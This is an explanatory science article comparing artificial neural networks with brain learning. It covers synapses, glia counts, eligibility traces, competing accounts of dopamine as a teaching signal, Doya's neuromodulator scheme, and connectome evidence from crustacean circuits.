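# Chemical signalling and glial cells in brain learning, and what artificial neural networks leave out

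## What do artificial networks keep from the brain, and what do they leave out?

Artificial neural networks are computer programs loosely based on the cells of the brain. They underlie chatbots, image recognisers and most other current AI systems, and they learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units. Brains also learn by adjusting connections, between cells called neurons. But standard artificial networks do not directly model the chemicals that diffuse through the fluid between brain cells, the slow reactions inside those cells, or the cells that are not neurons. These make up about half of the brain's cells, and most of them are glia, which surround, insulate and maintain the neurons.

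Etter (2025), in *The brain as a blueprint*, lists the features that artificial networks took from the brain: units that pass information, connection strengths that change with learning, a nonlinear response in each unit, and many layers. Etter describes the omissions as ranging "from inhibitory interneurons to glial cells".

### Neurons and fast synapses

A neuron has a cell body, thin branches (dendrites) that receive signals from other neurons, and an axon that carries signals away. Proteins in its outer membrane, called ion channels, let small charged atoms through. *Semiconducting Polymers for Neural Applications* gives a typical resting voltage of about 60 millivolts, with the inside of the neuron negative relative to the outside. If incoming signals push the voltage far enough toward zero, more channels open and a pulse called an action potential, lasting one or two milliseconds, travels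 down the axon. Action potentials are all-or-nothing, so a stronger input produces more of them without making each one bigger.

The axon ends at a synapse, a junction where it almost touches the next neuron. *Communication Networks in the Brain* (Lovinger, 2008) describes how the signal crosses it. When the pulse arrives, the calcium concentration in the axon's tip rises. The calcium makes small packets of a chemical, the neurotransmitter, fuse with the membrane and empty into a gap 20 to 50 nanometres wide. The molecules cross the gap and bind to receptor proteins on the other side. Transporter proteins then clear the neurotransmitter away, which keeps the signal short.

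Fast receptors are ion channels. When a transmitter binds to one, its pore opens, and current flows into the receiving neuron within one to two milliseconds of the pulse's arrival. Pores that admit sodium, usually opened by glutamate, move the neuron closer to firing, while pores that admit chloride, usually opened by GABA, hold it back.

A synapse can become stronger or weaker. It can strengthen, for example, when the sending side releases more transmitter or the receiving side adds receptors. Neuroscientists call both temporary and lasting changes in strength synaptic plasticity, and most think the lasting ones are the main way brains store what they learn. Brains have many synapses available for this storage. *Multiscale Mechanobiology in Brain Physiology and Diseases* gives about 7,000 for each neuron in the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer.

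### Slow receptors and diffusing chemicals

A second family of receptors, the metabotropic receptors, has no pore. Most of them work through a G-protein attached to them inside the cell. When a transmitter binds, the G-protein splits into two parts. In one of Lovinger's examples, one part switches on an enzyme that makes cyclic AMP, a small messenger molecule. Cyclic AMP acts on other enzymes, which attach phosphate groups to proteins and so change what the proteins do. The other part can open a separate potassium channel, making the neuron less likely to fire. Some of these reactions also change which genes the cell uses.

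Metabotropic receptors act through many steps, which takes time. Macmillan's textbook chapter *22.3 Communication at Synapses* gives seconds to minutes for them to open or close channels, but some act faster. *Mechanisms of neuromodulatory volume transmission* (Özçete, Banerjee and Kaeser, 2024) describes dopamine receptors whose effect begins within tens of milliseconds. Still, metabotropic receptors mostly change how a neuron responds to its fast inputs, and do little to make it fire directly.

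Neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine, serotonin and noradrenaline, act mainly through these receptors. They change the way many neurons or synapses respond, usually over seconds or longer. *Impact of distinct neurotransmitter release modes on neuronal signaling* (Zhang, Monteggia and Kavalali, 2025) puts fast synaptic release at a few milliseconds or less and neuromodulation at seconds to minutes, sometimes hours. Neurons also release more than a hundred kinds of neuropeptides, short protein-like messengers that act slowly too.

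Axons release many of these chemicals at places with no synapse opposite, and the chemicals drift to nearby receptors. This is called volume transmission. How far they drift is in dispute. *Chemical multiplexing in the nervous system*, a review, gives tens to hundreds of micrometres for neuropeptides. Zheng, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report a much shorter distance in *Optical insights into spatial precision and release heterogeneity of neuromodulatory transmission*. In slices of rodent brain, they gave neurons a protein that lights up on contact with serotonin, triggered release with brief electrical pulses, and measured how the glow faded with distance. It fell to about 37% of its peak within roughly 0.7 micrometres. Oxytocin, a neuropeptide, gave nearly the same figure.

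The two accounts may be compatible. A sensitive receptor could respond to peptide concentrations too low for the glowing protein to detect, and different peptides may travel different distances. For dopamine, Özçete and colleagues estimate that the concentration drops from hundreds of millimolar at the point of release to nanomolar levels within micrometres and a few milliseconds. If that is typical, each release of a neuromodulator stays local, and it reaches large parts of the brain because the axons that release it branch widely and have many release sites.

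### Glia, and how many there are

Three kinds of glia come up most often in research on learning. Astrocytes have fine branches that surround synapses, take up released neurotransmitter and regulate the surrounding fluid. Researchers have long disputed whether astrocytes also signal to neurons. Oligodendrocytes wrap axons in myelin, a fatty insulation that speeds up action potentials. Microglia are the brain's resident immune cells.

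The human brain has roughly as many glia as neurons, though popular accounts often say it has ten times as many. Von Bartheld, Bahney and Herculano-Houzel (2016), in *The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells in the human brain*, found that this claim, along with a supposed total of one trillion glia, had been repeated for half a century. The original tissue counts had supported a ratio of about one to one, with 40 to 130 billion glia. Researchers have since found a similar ratio with a newer method, in which they dissolve brain tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei, stain the nuclei of neurons and count both the stained and unstained nuclei. The best-known result, as recorded in BioNumbers' *Overall non-neuronal/neuronal ratio in adult brain*, is about 171 billion cells, 86 billion of them neurons. The remaining 85 billion include blood vessel cells, so by this count there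 are slightly fewer glia than neurons.

The widely cited figure of 86 billion neurons is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that it comes from four male brains and supports only a range of 73 to 99 billion for the average. A second team used the same method on five female brains and got 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has explained the difference. These uncertainties are still far too small to support the claim that glia outnumber neurons ten to one.

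The ratio of glia to neurons varies from place to place. *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex* reports 1.5 glia per neuron in a patch of human cortex and 0.4 in a patch of mouse cortex. The mix of glial types also varies. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers in the human cerebral and cerebellar cortex* reviews counts of human neocortex in which oligodendrocytes make up about three quarters of the glia. Astrocytes make up a fifth in men and less than a fifth in women, or roughly one astrocyte for every four neurons.

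The higher ratio of glia to neurons in humans is weak evidence that glia contribute to intelligence, though some writers have taken it as a sign that they do. As *Human astrocytes* notes, the proportion of glia is even higher in elephants and whales, and bigger neurons may simply need more upkeep. Evidence that glia play a part in learning has to come from what the cells do.

### The artificial unit

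An artificial network reduces the neuron to one line of arithmetic:

$$y = f\left(\sum_i w_i x_i + b\right)$$

The inputs $x_i$ represent the activity of other units, and each weight $w_i$ represents the strength of one synapse, positive if the synapse excites and negative if it inhibits. The bias $b$ sets how easily the unit responds. The function $f$ makes the unit nonlinear; a common choice leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

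Suppose a unit has two inputs, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, with weights $0.8$ and $-0.6$ and a bias of $-0.1$. The sum is $0.8 - 0.3 - 0.1 = 0.4$, and the output is also $0.4$. If the second, inhibitory input rises to $1.5$, the sum falls to $-0.2$. Because the sum is negative, the output is zero.

Learning means changing the weights. If the output for the original inputs should have been 1, the error can be measured as half the squared difference, $\tfrac{1}{2}(y-1)^2$. The slope of this error with respect to each weight is $(y-1)x_i$, which is $-0.6$ for the first weight and $-0.3$ for the second. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its slope. With a step size of $0.1$, the weights become $0.86$ and $-0.57$, the bias becomes $-0.04$, and the output rises from $0.4$ to $0.535$. Repeating this over enough examples shrinks the errors. In a network with many layers, the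 backpropagation algorithm calculates the slopes for all the weights by passing errors backward from the output. Etter doubts that brains do the same, partly because the backward pass has to reuse the exact strengths of the forward connections, while real synapses carry signals one way.

The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, is built from such units. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention adds a weighted mixture of other tokens' lists to each token's list. The network computes the weights afresh for each text, based on how well the lists match. Ordinary units then process the result. During training, gradient descent adjusts the network until it assigns a high probability to the next token in the text.

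### What drops out

The product $w_i x_i$ reasonably approximates a fast synapse. It leaves out anything that would change $w$, $b$ or $f$ across many units at once while the network is running, and any process inside the unit that outlasts the current input. The table compares the main omissions with the fast synapse. The entry for astrocytes draws on Quanta Magazine's *Once Thought To Support Neurons, Astrocytes Turn Out To Be in Charge*, and the figures for diffusing chemicals come from the studies above. The figures for chemistry inside cells, myelin and microglia are rough orders of magnitude.

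| Feature | Main job | Timescale | Spatial reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast synapse (kept, as a weight) | Passes a signal from one neuron to another | A few milliseconds | Tens of nanometres |
| Neuromodulators | Change how neurons and synapses respond | Tens of milliseconds to hours, mostly seconds to minutes | Micrometres or less per release site, but many sites across the brain |
| Neuropeptides | Change how neurons respond, often alongside a fast transmitter | Seconds to hours | Disputed: under one micrometre to hundreds |
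| Chemistry inside cells | Relays receptor signals, alters proteins and gene use | Seconds to days | Part of one cell, or the whole of it |
| Astrocytes | Regulate the fluid around synapses; may signal to neurons | Seconds to minutes for waves of calcium | Up to 2 million synapses per human cell |
| Myelin-forming cells | Insulate axons and speed their signals | Days to weeks for new myelin | Dozens of axons per cell |
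| Microglia | Defend tissue and clear debris; may remove synapses | Minutes to days | Tens of micrometres around each cell |

Most of these processes are far slower than signalling at a fast synapse, and several affect many connections at once. They are therefore poorly suited to carrying the rapid detail of a sentence or an image, but well placed to influence which connections change and when.

### Three meanings of "matters"

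Saying that one of these features matters for learning can mean that brains cannot learn without it, that it carries information about what they learn, or that any capable learner, including a machine, needs it or an equivalent. People often switch between these meanings when they argue about AI and the brain.

Oxygen shows why the conditions a brain needs for learning should be kept separate from whatever determines what it learns. The brain is about 2% of the body's weight but accounts for up to 20% of its resting energy use, according to *Multiscale Mechanobiology in Brain Physiology and Diseases*, and it depends on oxygen to supply that energy. Neurons begin to die after a few minutes without oxygen, so a brain can't learn without it. But oxygen doesn't determine whether a person learns a phone number or the violin, and a computer can learn without oxygen.

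A claim that learners need an equivalent of, say, astrocytes is worth arguing over only if it specifies what the equivalent has to do. Electricity, for example, is the computer's equivalent of oxygen if "equivalent" means any source of energy, but then the claim is only that physical machines need power.

Biologists call a factor permissive if it merely has to be present for learning to occur, as oxygen does, and instructive if it carries information about what the animal learns. Showing that learning fails when a factor is removed doesn't establish which kind it is, since removing oxygen would have the same result. A better test is to supply the signal artificially at a chosen moment and see whether the animal learns about what was happening then. Dopamine is the best-known candidate for passing this test.

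An artificial network may not need its own version of a brain signal, even an instructive one, because gradient descent already computes a separate correction for every weight. Researchers can test whether a feature of the brain is useful to a machine by comparing networks with and without it. For example, real neurons generally either excite or inhibit their targets, whereas an artificial unit can do both through different weights. Etter reports that networks that follow the biological rule can train as efficiently as ordinary ones, provided the inhibition keeps the excitatory signals centred and scaled. This suggests that a machine can adopt or ignore the rule with little loss of training efficiency, though the rule may still matter in brains.

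The same care applies to strong statements from neuroscientists. Stephen Smith, a pioneer of research on astrocyte signalling, told Quanta Magazine that "no neural circuit would work at all" without continual fine-tuning by neuromodulators. This may well be true, but it is a claim about what brains need to run. Brains also need oxygen, so the claim doesn't by itself show that artificial networks need an equivalent of neuromodulators.

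## How do neuromodulators control what a synapse learns?

Rewards usually arrive after the brain activity that led to them. Suppose a baby reaches for a bottle of milk and gets it on the third try. The neurons that produced that reach may have stopped firing a second before the milk arrives, and many others have fired since. To learn from the milk, the brain has to strengthen the synapses that produced the third reach, though they are no longer active, and leave most others unchanged.

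The classic account of synaptic plasticity doesn't solve this problem. In Hebbian learning, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, a synapse changes when the neurons on both sides of it are active together, whether or not that activity led to a good outcome.

### The three-factor rule

Theorists deal with the delay by adding a third factor. Joint activity of the two neurons leaves a short-lived mark at their synapse, which theorists call an eligibility trace. The trace doesn't change the synapse's strength. It makes the synapse ready to change if another signal, such as a burst of dopamine, arrives before the trace fades. Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, date such three-factor rules to the 1960s. A simple version is:

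$$\Delta w = \eta \, M \, E(t), \qquad E(t) = E_0 \, e^{-t/\tau}$$

Here $\Delta w$ is the change in the synapse's strength, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $M$ is the modulatory signal. The trace $E$ starts at $E_0$ and fades with time constant $\tau$.

Suppose the trace starts at 1 and has a time constant of 1 second, the learning rate is 0.1, and a reward produces a brief modulatory signal $M$ of 0.5. If the reward comes after 1 second, the trace has fallen to 0.37 and the synapse strengthens by $0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.37$, or about 0.018. If the reward comes after 5 seconds, the trace is below 0.01 and the synapse strengthens by only about 0.0003. A synapse with no trace doesn't change, however large the reward. If $M$ is negative, for example because dopamine has dropped below its usual level, a synapse with a trace gets weaker.

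If the trace faded within a tenth of a second, the baby's brain could not connect the reach with the milk. If it lasted much longer than a second, the two failed reaches would gain almost as much strength as the successful one. Gerstner and colleagues recount that theorists used this reasoning to predict traces of about 0.2 to 2 seconds for simple actions, years before anyone had measured one directly.

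In this rule, every synapse that the modulator reaches receives the same value of $M$, and only the traces differ. Gerstner and colleagues also describe a more general rule in which each neuron has its own third factor. Backpropagation fits this general rule because each unit's third factor is a weighted sum of the errors in the next layer. A burst of dopamine, by contrast, sends one signal to thousands of synapses. Differences in receptors and local release make this signal less uniform, but it still carries far less detail than a gradient.

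### Traces in real synapses

Many excitatory synapses sit on spines, tiny bumps on a dendrite that grow as the synapse strengthens. *A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity of dendritic spines* (Yagishita et al., 2014) tested whether dopamine could make recently active spines in the nucleus accumbens grow. The nucleus accumbens is part of the striatum, a deep brain region that helps select actions and receives a dense supply of dopamine.

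The experimenters used a flash of light to release glutamate beside a single spine, then made the receiving neuron fire three times. They repeated this pairing ten times in a second. They used separate light pulses to trigger a 0.3-second burst of dopamine from axons they had made sensitive to light, a technique called optogenetics. Pairing without dopamine left the spine unchanged. Spines grew only when the dopamine came between 0.3 and 2 seconds after the glutamate. According to Gerstner and colleagues, dopamine had no effect if it came a second before the pairing began or five seconds after.

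*Signaling models for dopamine-dependent temporal contiguity in striatal synaptic plasticity* (Urakubo, Yagishita and colleagues, 2020) uses a computer model to explain this window. The key component is AC1, an enzyme that makes the messenger cyclic AMP. AC1 works only when calcium (on a carrier protein) and part of a G-protein are both attached to it. Calcium enters the spine when both neurons fire, and a dopamine receptor releases the G-protein part. In the model, calcium takes about 0.3 seconds to affect the enzyme, and its effect then fades over about 2 seconds. Dopamine acts almost at once, so it has to arrive while the calcium effect lasts.

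Experiments support parts of this explanation. A drug that blocks AC1 prevented the next enzyme in the chain, protein kinase A, from becoming active in spines, and blocking protein kinase A stopped the spines from growing. The initial 0.3-second delay is less well supported, because the modellers built it in to match earlier measurements and nobody knows what causes it. With this delay, the real trace doesn't start at its peak, although the simple equation assumes it does.

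*A silent eligibility trace enables dopamine-dependent synaptic plasticity for reinforcement learning* (Shindou et al.) tested the same idea with electrical recordings from the mouse striatum, and also found that dopamine arriving later could strengthen a synapse that carried a silent trace. Elsewhere in the brain, the time windows are longer and the chemicals differ. Kaiwen He and colleagues (2015) found that noradrenaline strengthens recently active synapses in slices of cortex, while serotonin weakens them. They had to fire the neurons on either side of the synapse in opposite orders to get the two effects, which suggests that a synapse can carry separate traces for strengthening and weakening.

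In the hippocampus, which brains need to form memories of events, dopamine can even reverse the direction of a change. A synapse there normally weakens when the receiving neuron fires just before the sending one. Brzosko, Schultz and Paulsen found in *Retroactive modulation of spike timing-dependent plasticity by dopamine* that dopamine can make the same sequence strengthen the synapse. The table compares these windows, using figures from Gerstner and colleagues' review. Each delay is measured from the end of the paired activity.

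| Region | Modulator | When it still works | Effect on the synapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striatum | Dopamine | At 1 second, but not 4 | Strengthens it |
| Cortex | Noradrenaline | At 5 seconds, but not 10 | Strengthens it |
| Cortex | Serotonin | At 2.5 seconds, but not 5 | Weakens it |
| Hippocampus | Dopamine | At 1 minute, but not 30 | Turns weakening into strengthening |
| Hippocampus, for long-term storage | Dopamine and others | Up to about an hour | Makes an earlier change last |

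A window of a second or two suits the learning of actions. The hour-long trace probably serves a different purpose, since it determines which changes last rather than which occur. Most of this evidence comes from brain slices in which experimenters forced neurons to fire in regular patterns. It shows that synapses can keep a trace and respond to a late signal, but not what dopamine normally signals to them.

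### Dopamine as a reward prediction error

By the late 1960s, psychologists had found that reward alone is not enough to produce learning. In a typical experiment, a rat first learns that a tone predicts food. The experimenter then presents a light together with the tone, always followed by the same food. When the light later appears alone, the rat barely responds to it. Leon Kamin discovered this effect and called it blocking. Because the tone already predicts the food, the food is not a surprise, and the rat learns little about the light.

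Models of learning therefore use a prediction error, the difference between what happens and what the animal expected. In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended the idea to events that unfold over time, in a method called temporal-difference learning. Its reward prediction error is:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(\text{next}) - V(\text{now})$$

The reward received at this moment is $r$. In animals, its size depends partly on innate drives such as hunger. $V$ is the total reward the learner expects from a given situation onward, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. After each step, $V(\text{now})$ moves by a fraction of $\delta$.

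Suppose a bell sounds at unpredictable times and is followed one step later by juice worth 1, with $\gamma$ at 0.9. At first every $V$ is zero, so the juice produces an error of $1 + 0 - 0 = 1$. After training, the bell's value has risen to 1. The juice now produces an error of $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$, and the unexpected bell produces an error of $0 + 0.9 \times 1 - 0 = 0.9$. If no juice follows the bell, the error is $0 + 0 - 1 = -1$.

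Dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like this. Schultz, Dayan and Montague made the comparison in 1997, and *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) summarises their results. Between 55 and 80% of the recorded neurons fired more when an unexpected reward or a reward-predicting cue appeared. They fired at their usual rate when a fully expected reward arrived, and less when an expected reward did not come. Other laboratories have since found similar patterns in several species, using several ways of measuring dopamine.

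Replacing $M$ with $\delta$ in the three-factor rule gives the standard account of reward learning. Unexpected rewards strengthen recently active synapses, disappointments weaken them, and expected rewards leave them unchanged.

Dopamine neurons' firing can match a formula without dopamine causing the learning. Steinberg and colleagues (2013) tested for causation by trying to undo blocking. They trained rats with one cue, then added a second cue while keeping the reward the same, and stimulated dopamine neurons with light as the reward arrived. This in effect added a prediction error where there should have been none. The rats then responded to the second cue more than rats stimulated at other times did. Later experimenters briefly silenced dopamine neurons and got the opposite effect, similar to that of a disappointing reward.

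Dopamine thus meets the criterion for an instructive signal, at least in part, because its timing affects which cue the animal learns about. AI has a functional counterpart to this particular signal in temporal-difference learning. This method has trained programs to play backgammon and chess at master level, as Dudhabhate and Costa recount, and it remains a basis of many systems that learn from reward.

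### More than one kind of error

Even in 1997, between a fifth and nearly half of the neurons didn't fit the formula. In some later work, neurons still compute a prediction error, but different neurons can compute different versions of it.

Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, proposed that some neurons weigh good surprises more heavily and others bad ones. Suppose a reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A neuron that learns equally from both kinds of surprise settles on an expectation of 0.5. A neuron that learns three times as much from good surprises settles on the expectation $V$ where $3(1 - V) = V$, which is 0.75, and one with the opposite bias settles on 0.25. Together, such neurons represent the range of possible rewards as well as the average. In recordings from mice that received varying amounts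 of reward, different dopamine neurons switched from firing less to firing more at different reward sizes. These switch points matched the neurons' biases roughly as the theory predicts. The idea came from machine learning, where programs that learn a whole distribution of rewards had outperformed those that learn only the average.

Other experiments suggest that some dopamine errors are unrelated to reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) let rats learn, without any reward, that one neutral cue follows another. Dopamine release in two parts of the striatum tracked errors in predicting the neutral cues, and later errors in predicting reward. In mice, Kutlu (2022) found that new but meaningless cues also trigger dopamine release, which fades as the animals get used to them. Animals normally find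 it harder to learn about a cue once it is familiar. Raising or lowering the dopamine response while the mice were getting used to a cue changed how well they later learned that it predicted something.

Changing when a cue appears can also separate learning from value. In *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning* (2022), Seitz, Hoang and colleagues presented a cue after a reward instead of before it. Animals still learned to associate the two, but silencing dopamine neurons as the reward gave way to the cue abolished this learning. Seitz and colleagues conclude that dopamine errors are a general teaching signal and don't represent value.

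Another kind of error concerns the animal's own actions. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go left or right depending on whether they heard mostly low or high tones. In the tail, or rear end, of the striatum, dopamine rose when the mice moved toward the side opposite the recorded half of the brain, and hardly responded to reward. They interpret this as an action prediction error, which is the difference between the action taken and how strongly the animal's past behaviour predicted it. If a mouse hearing a high tone has a 20% chance of going left and goes left, the error is $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$. Once the habit has formed and the chance is 90%, the error is 0.1.

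Consistent with this, the recorded signal shrank as the mice learned the task, even after the researchers allowed for changes in speed and turning. It grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise. Destroying the dopamine neurons that supply this area slowed learning and lowered the mice's best scores. When the researchers stimulated dopamine release there as a mouse made its choice, the mouse gradually became more likely to repeat that choice for that sound, but the mice showed no preference for places where they received the stimulation.

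An action error can't teach a task by itself, because it reinforces whatever the animal already does. In Greenstreet and colleagues' computer model, a learner with only action errors kept choosing at random. A learner with only reward errors mastered the task, and one with both learned it faster. In real mice, silencing neurons in the tail of the striatum likewise had little effect early in training. It had a consistent effect only once the mice were choosing correctly more than about 65% of the time. The same area also responds to threats, so action errors can't fully explain dopamine there.

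### Does dopamine set the direction of learning or its speed?

Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023) depart further from the standard account in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*. They argue that natural dopamine bursts determine how much an animal learns from a trial, and that some other signal determines whether it learns to do more or less of what it just did.

Researchers trained thirsty mice to expect sweetened water after a tone. The water came regardless of what the mice did, but they could collect it faster if they prepared by licking in advance. Among nine mice, those with larger dopamine responses to the early rewards tended to prepare less later, with a correlation of −0.85. If those responses were the error signal that drives learning, mice with larger responses would be more likely to prepare more.

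The researchers then stimulated dopamine neurons in new mice as the water arrived, using brief pulses that roughly doubled the natural dopamine response. Five mice received the pulses only on trials when they had licked in advance, and six received them only on trials when they had not. The first group ended up licking less in advance than the second, although the standard account predicts that extra dopamine after advance licking should encourage it.

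The learning-rate account explains this odd result by assuming that the mice learn from how quickly they collect the water. A mouse that has licked in advance is doing nearly as well as it can, so most surprises are disappointments, and faster learning amplifies their effect. A mouse that hasn't prepared is mostly surprised by doing better than usual, so faster learning amplifies the effect of these pleasant surprises instead.

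When the team used pulses several times stronger than a natural reward response, extra dopamine after licking did increase licking. Strong pulses also taught the mice to respond to a flash of light that predicted the pulses, while pulses of roughly natural size failed to do so over about 750 trials. Coddington and colleagues point out that stimulation this strong is common in the field, so some earlier evidence that dopamine acts as an error signal may reflect unnaturally large bursts. However, the groups were small, with only four mice in the strong-pulse version of the licking test, and the explanation depends on a model of what the mice were trying to improve.

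If Coddington and colleagues are right, dopamine is instructive in a weaker sense than the standard account assumes. It would signal when the brain should learn more, but the direction of the change would have to come from another source.

### Looking back from the reward

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, reject the reward prediction error account of dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, where the evidence for it had seemed strongest. They propose that animals learn mainly by looking backward. When something important happens, the brain checks which cues came before it more often than expected by chance. In their account, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning.

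Bayes' rule can convert a backward association into a prediction. Suppose an animal gets 10 rewards an hour, and a bell precedes 8 of them. If the bell rings 20 times an hour, reward follows 8 of the 20 rings, so the chance of reward after a ring is 40%. The two ways of learning often give the same answer, so ordinary experiments rarely distinguish them.

Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests in which the theories disagree, and used a glowing sensor protein to measure dopamine in mice. In one of the simplest tests, mice with no laboratory experience received drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. The dopamine response grew in every mouse, whereas under the standard account it should have been largest at first, when the sugar was least expected, and then shrunk slightly. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so the growth didn't come from slowly discovering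 that they liked sugar.

Another test weakened the backward association while leaving the forward one intact. Every cue still led to reward, but extra rewards also came without a cue. The dopamine response to the cue fell faster than it did when rewards stopped altogether. In a third experiment, one cue predicted a second cue, which predicted reward, and the experimenters suppressed dopamine from the second cue until the reward. Temporal-difference learning passes value back one step at a time, so this should have prevented learning about the first cue, but every mouse still learned about it.

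These results are strong evidence against the usual versions of temporal-difference learning, but weaker evidence against the whole family. The family's predictions depend on how the animal divides time into separate situations, and theorists can choose that division in many ways. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out every choice. Recordings also differ on whether dopamine responses shift gradually from the reward back toward the cue during learning, as temporal-difference models predict. Amo, Matias and colleagues (2022) reported this shift, but Jeong and colleagues did not see it.

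The argument has continued. Garr, Cheng and Jeong (2024), in *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies*, found that dopamine responses depend on the link between a particular cue and its own reward. Qian and colleagues compared two ways of weakening that link: adding rewards without warning and adding rewards announced by a different cue. Either way, the original cue precedes a smaller share of the rewards, so if animals learn by looking backward from rewards, the association should weaken in both cases. Qian and colleagues found a stronger effect when the extra rewards came without warning, and took this as evidence that animals learn by predicting forward. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) replies that animals may treat the two cues as much the same. Every announced reward would then still follow "a cue", which would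 protect the association. The objection is reasonable, but it also shows that the retrospective theory, like its rival, can accommodate conflicting results by adding an assumption.

In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) taught two groups of 19 mice that a tone predicted sugar water. One group waited a minute between trials and the other ten minutes. The first group needed 94 trials on average to learn and the second needed 8.8, so both took about the same total time, a result that any theory will have to explain. Dopamine responses to the tone followed the same pattern, appearing after 36 trials in the first group and 3.6 in the second. In a version with mild shocks, tripling the interval cut the number of trials needed to a third.

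A retrospective learner should behave this way if each reward triggers an update proportional to the time since the last one. A temporal-difference model can reproduce the result if its learning rate is ten times larger, but the standard model doesn't explain why the rate should depend on the interval. Burke and colleagues therefore have good evidence against treating each trial as a fixed unit of learning, but the evidence about what dopamine signals is less direct.

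The time between trials matters for another disputed observation, that dopamine sometimes climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. The original theory can't explain these ramps, but modified versions can. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (Floeder, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) found them only when the gap between trials was short relative to the trials themselves. Much of the work supporting retrospective learning, including Jeong's, Burke's and Floeder's, comes from Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory in San Francisco, so tests by other groups would be especially useful.

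Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers either to improve the temporal-difference account greatly or to abandon it. The evidence so far favours improving it rather than returning to any single formula. Dopamine responses in the ventral striatum often resemble reward prediction errors, but they also carry other information, and responses in other brain regions look quite different.

### Do other neuromodulators set the parameters of learning?

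Dopamine has dominated this research, but a learner needs more than an error signal. Kenji Doya (2002), in *Metalearning and neuromodulation*, proposed that the brain's main neuromodulators each control one quantity in a reinforcement learning algorithm. Dopamine carries the reward prediction error $\delta$, and three other chemicals adjust how the brain uses it:

| Neuromodulator | Parameter | What a higher value does |
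|---|---|---|
| Acetylcholine | Learning rate, $\alpha$ | Makes each error change expectations more |
| Serotonin | Discount factor, $\gamma$ | Gives distant rewards more weight |
| Noradrenaline | Inverse temperature, $\beta$ | Makes choices less random |

Each parameter makes a large difference to behaviour. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about 35% of its full value, and with 0.99 it is worth about 90%. To see the effect of $\beta$, the parameter linked to noradrenaline, suppose an animal values one action at 1 and another at 0, and picks each with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta \times \text{value}}$. It chooses the better action 73% of the time when $\beta$ is 1 and more than 99% of the time when $\beta$ is 5. A low $\beta$ helps an animal explore a new place, while a high $\beta$ helps it use what it already knows.

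Doya's proposal gave experimenters definite predictions to test. The general idea that neuromodulators tune learning has held up well, but the assignment of one role to each chemical has not. If Coddington and colleagues are right, dopamine sets the learning rate, the role Doya gave to acetylcholine. Gerstner and colleagues list noradrenaline, acetylcholine and dopamine as candidates for a surprise signal that speeds up learning, so several chemicals may share control of the learning rate. The review *Improving the adaptive and continuous learning capabilities of artificial neural networks* (2025), which considers how to build such signals into machines, describes a "many-to-one" relation in which several neuromodulators contribute to the same task.

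*Enhancing learning in spiking neural networks through neuronal heterogeneity and neuromodulatory signaling* (Rodriguez-Garcia, Mei and Ramaswamy, 2024) associates both dopamine and serotonin with reward-driven behaviour, and both acetylcholine and noradrenaline with arousal and shifts of attention.

Experiments in cortex by He and colleagues are even harder to fit into Doya's scheme. Noradrenaline and serotonin acted directly as third factors: noradrenaline strengthened recently active synapses and serotonin weakened them. Neither effect follows from a change in the randomness of choice or in the weight given to distant rewards. Noradrenaline may also influence synapses indirectly, through astrocytes. A neuromodulator's effect also depends on the brain region. In the cortex experiments, dopamine helped to strengthen synapses in frontal cortex but had no effect in visual cortex.

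## Can a wiring diagram predict behaviour without the chemistry?

A connectome is a map of the synaptic connections between neurons. To make one, researchers cut a preserved brain into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph each slice with an electron microscope, and trace every neuron through the slices. The worm *C. elegans* was the first animal with a complete connectome, and researchers have since finished several for adult fruit flies. These maps leave out the diffusing chemicals. A simulation based on the map should still act much like the animal if those chemicals only fine-tune behaviour, but it should fail wherever the animal's state matters if they determine which connections work at a given moment.

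### One circuit, several rhythms

The oldest evidence comes from the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. A cluster of about 30 neurons there, the stomatogastric ganglion, produces two rhythms. The pyloric rhythm filters food, repeats about once a second and runs all the time. The gastric mill rhythm chews food, repeats about every ten seconds and starts only when other neurons set it off. Researchers have identified the neurons behind both rhythms and mapped their connections.

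Even this small circuit was hard to map. Eve Marder, who has studied it for decades, recalls in *Understanding Brains* (2015) that recordings from three types of lobster neuron once fitted nine different wiring diagrams. Marder and Judith Eisen found the right one by killing individual neurons with light. Marder calls a wiring diagram "absolutely necessary" for understanding such a circuit, but it isn't sufficient, because the circuit's output also depends on its chemical surroundings. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* reports that more than 30 substances modulate the ganglion.

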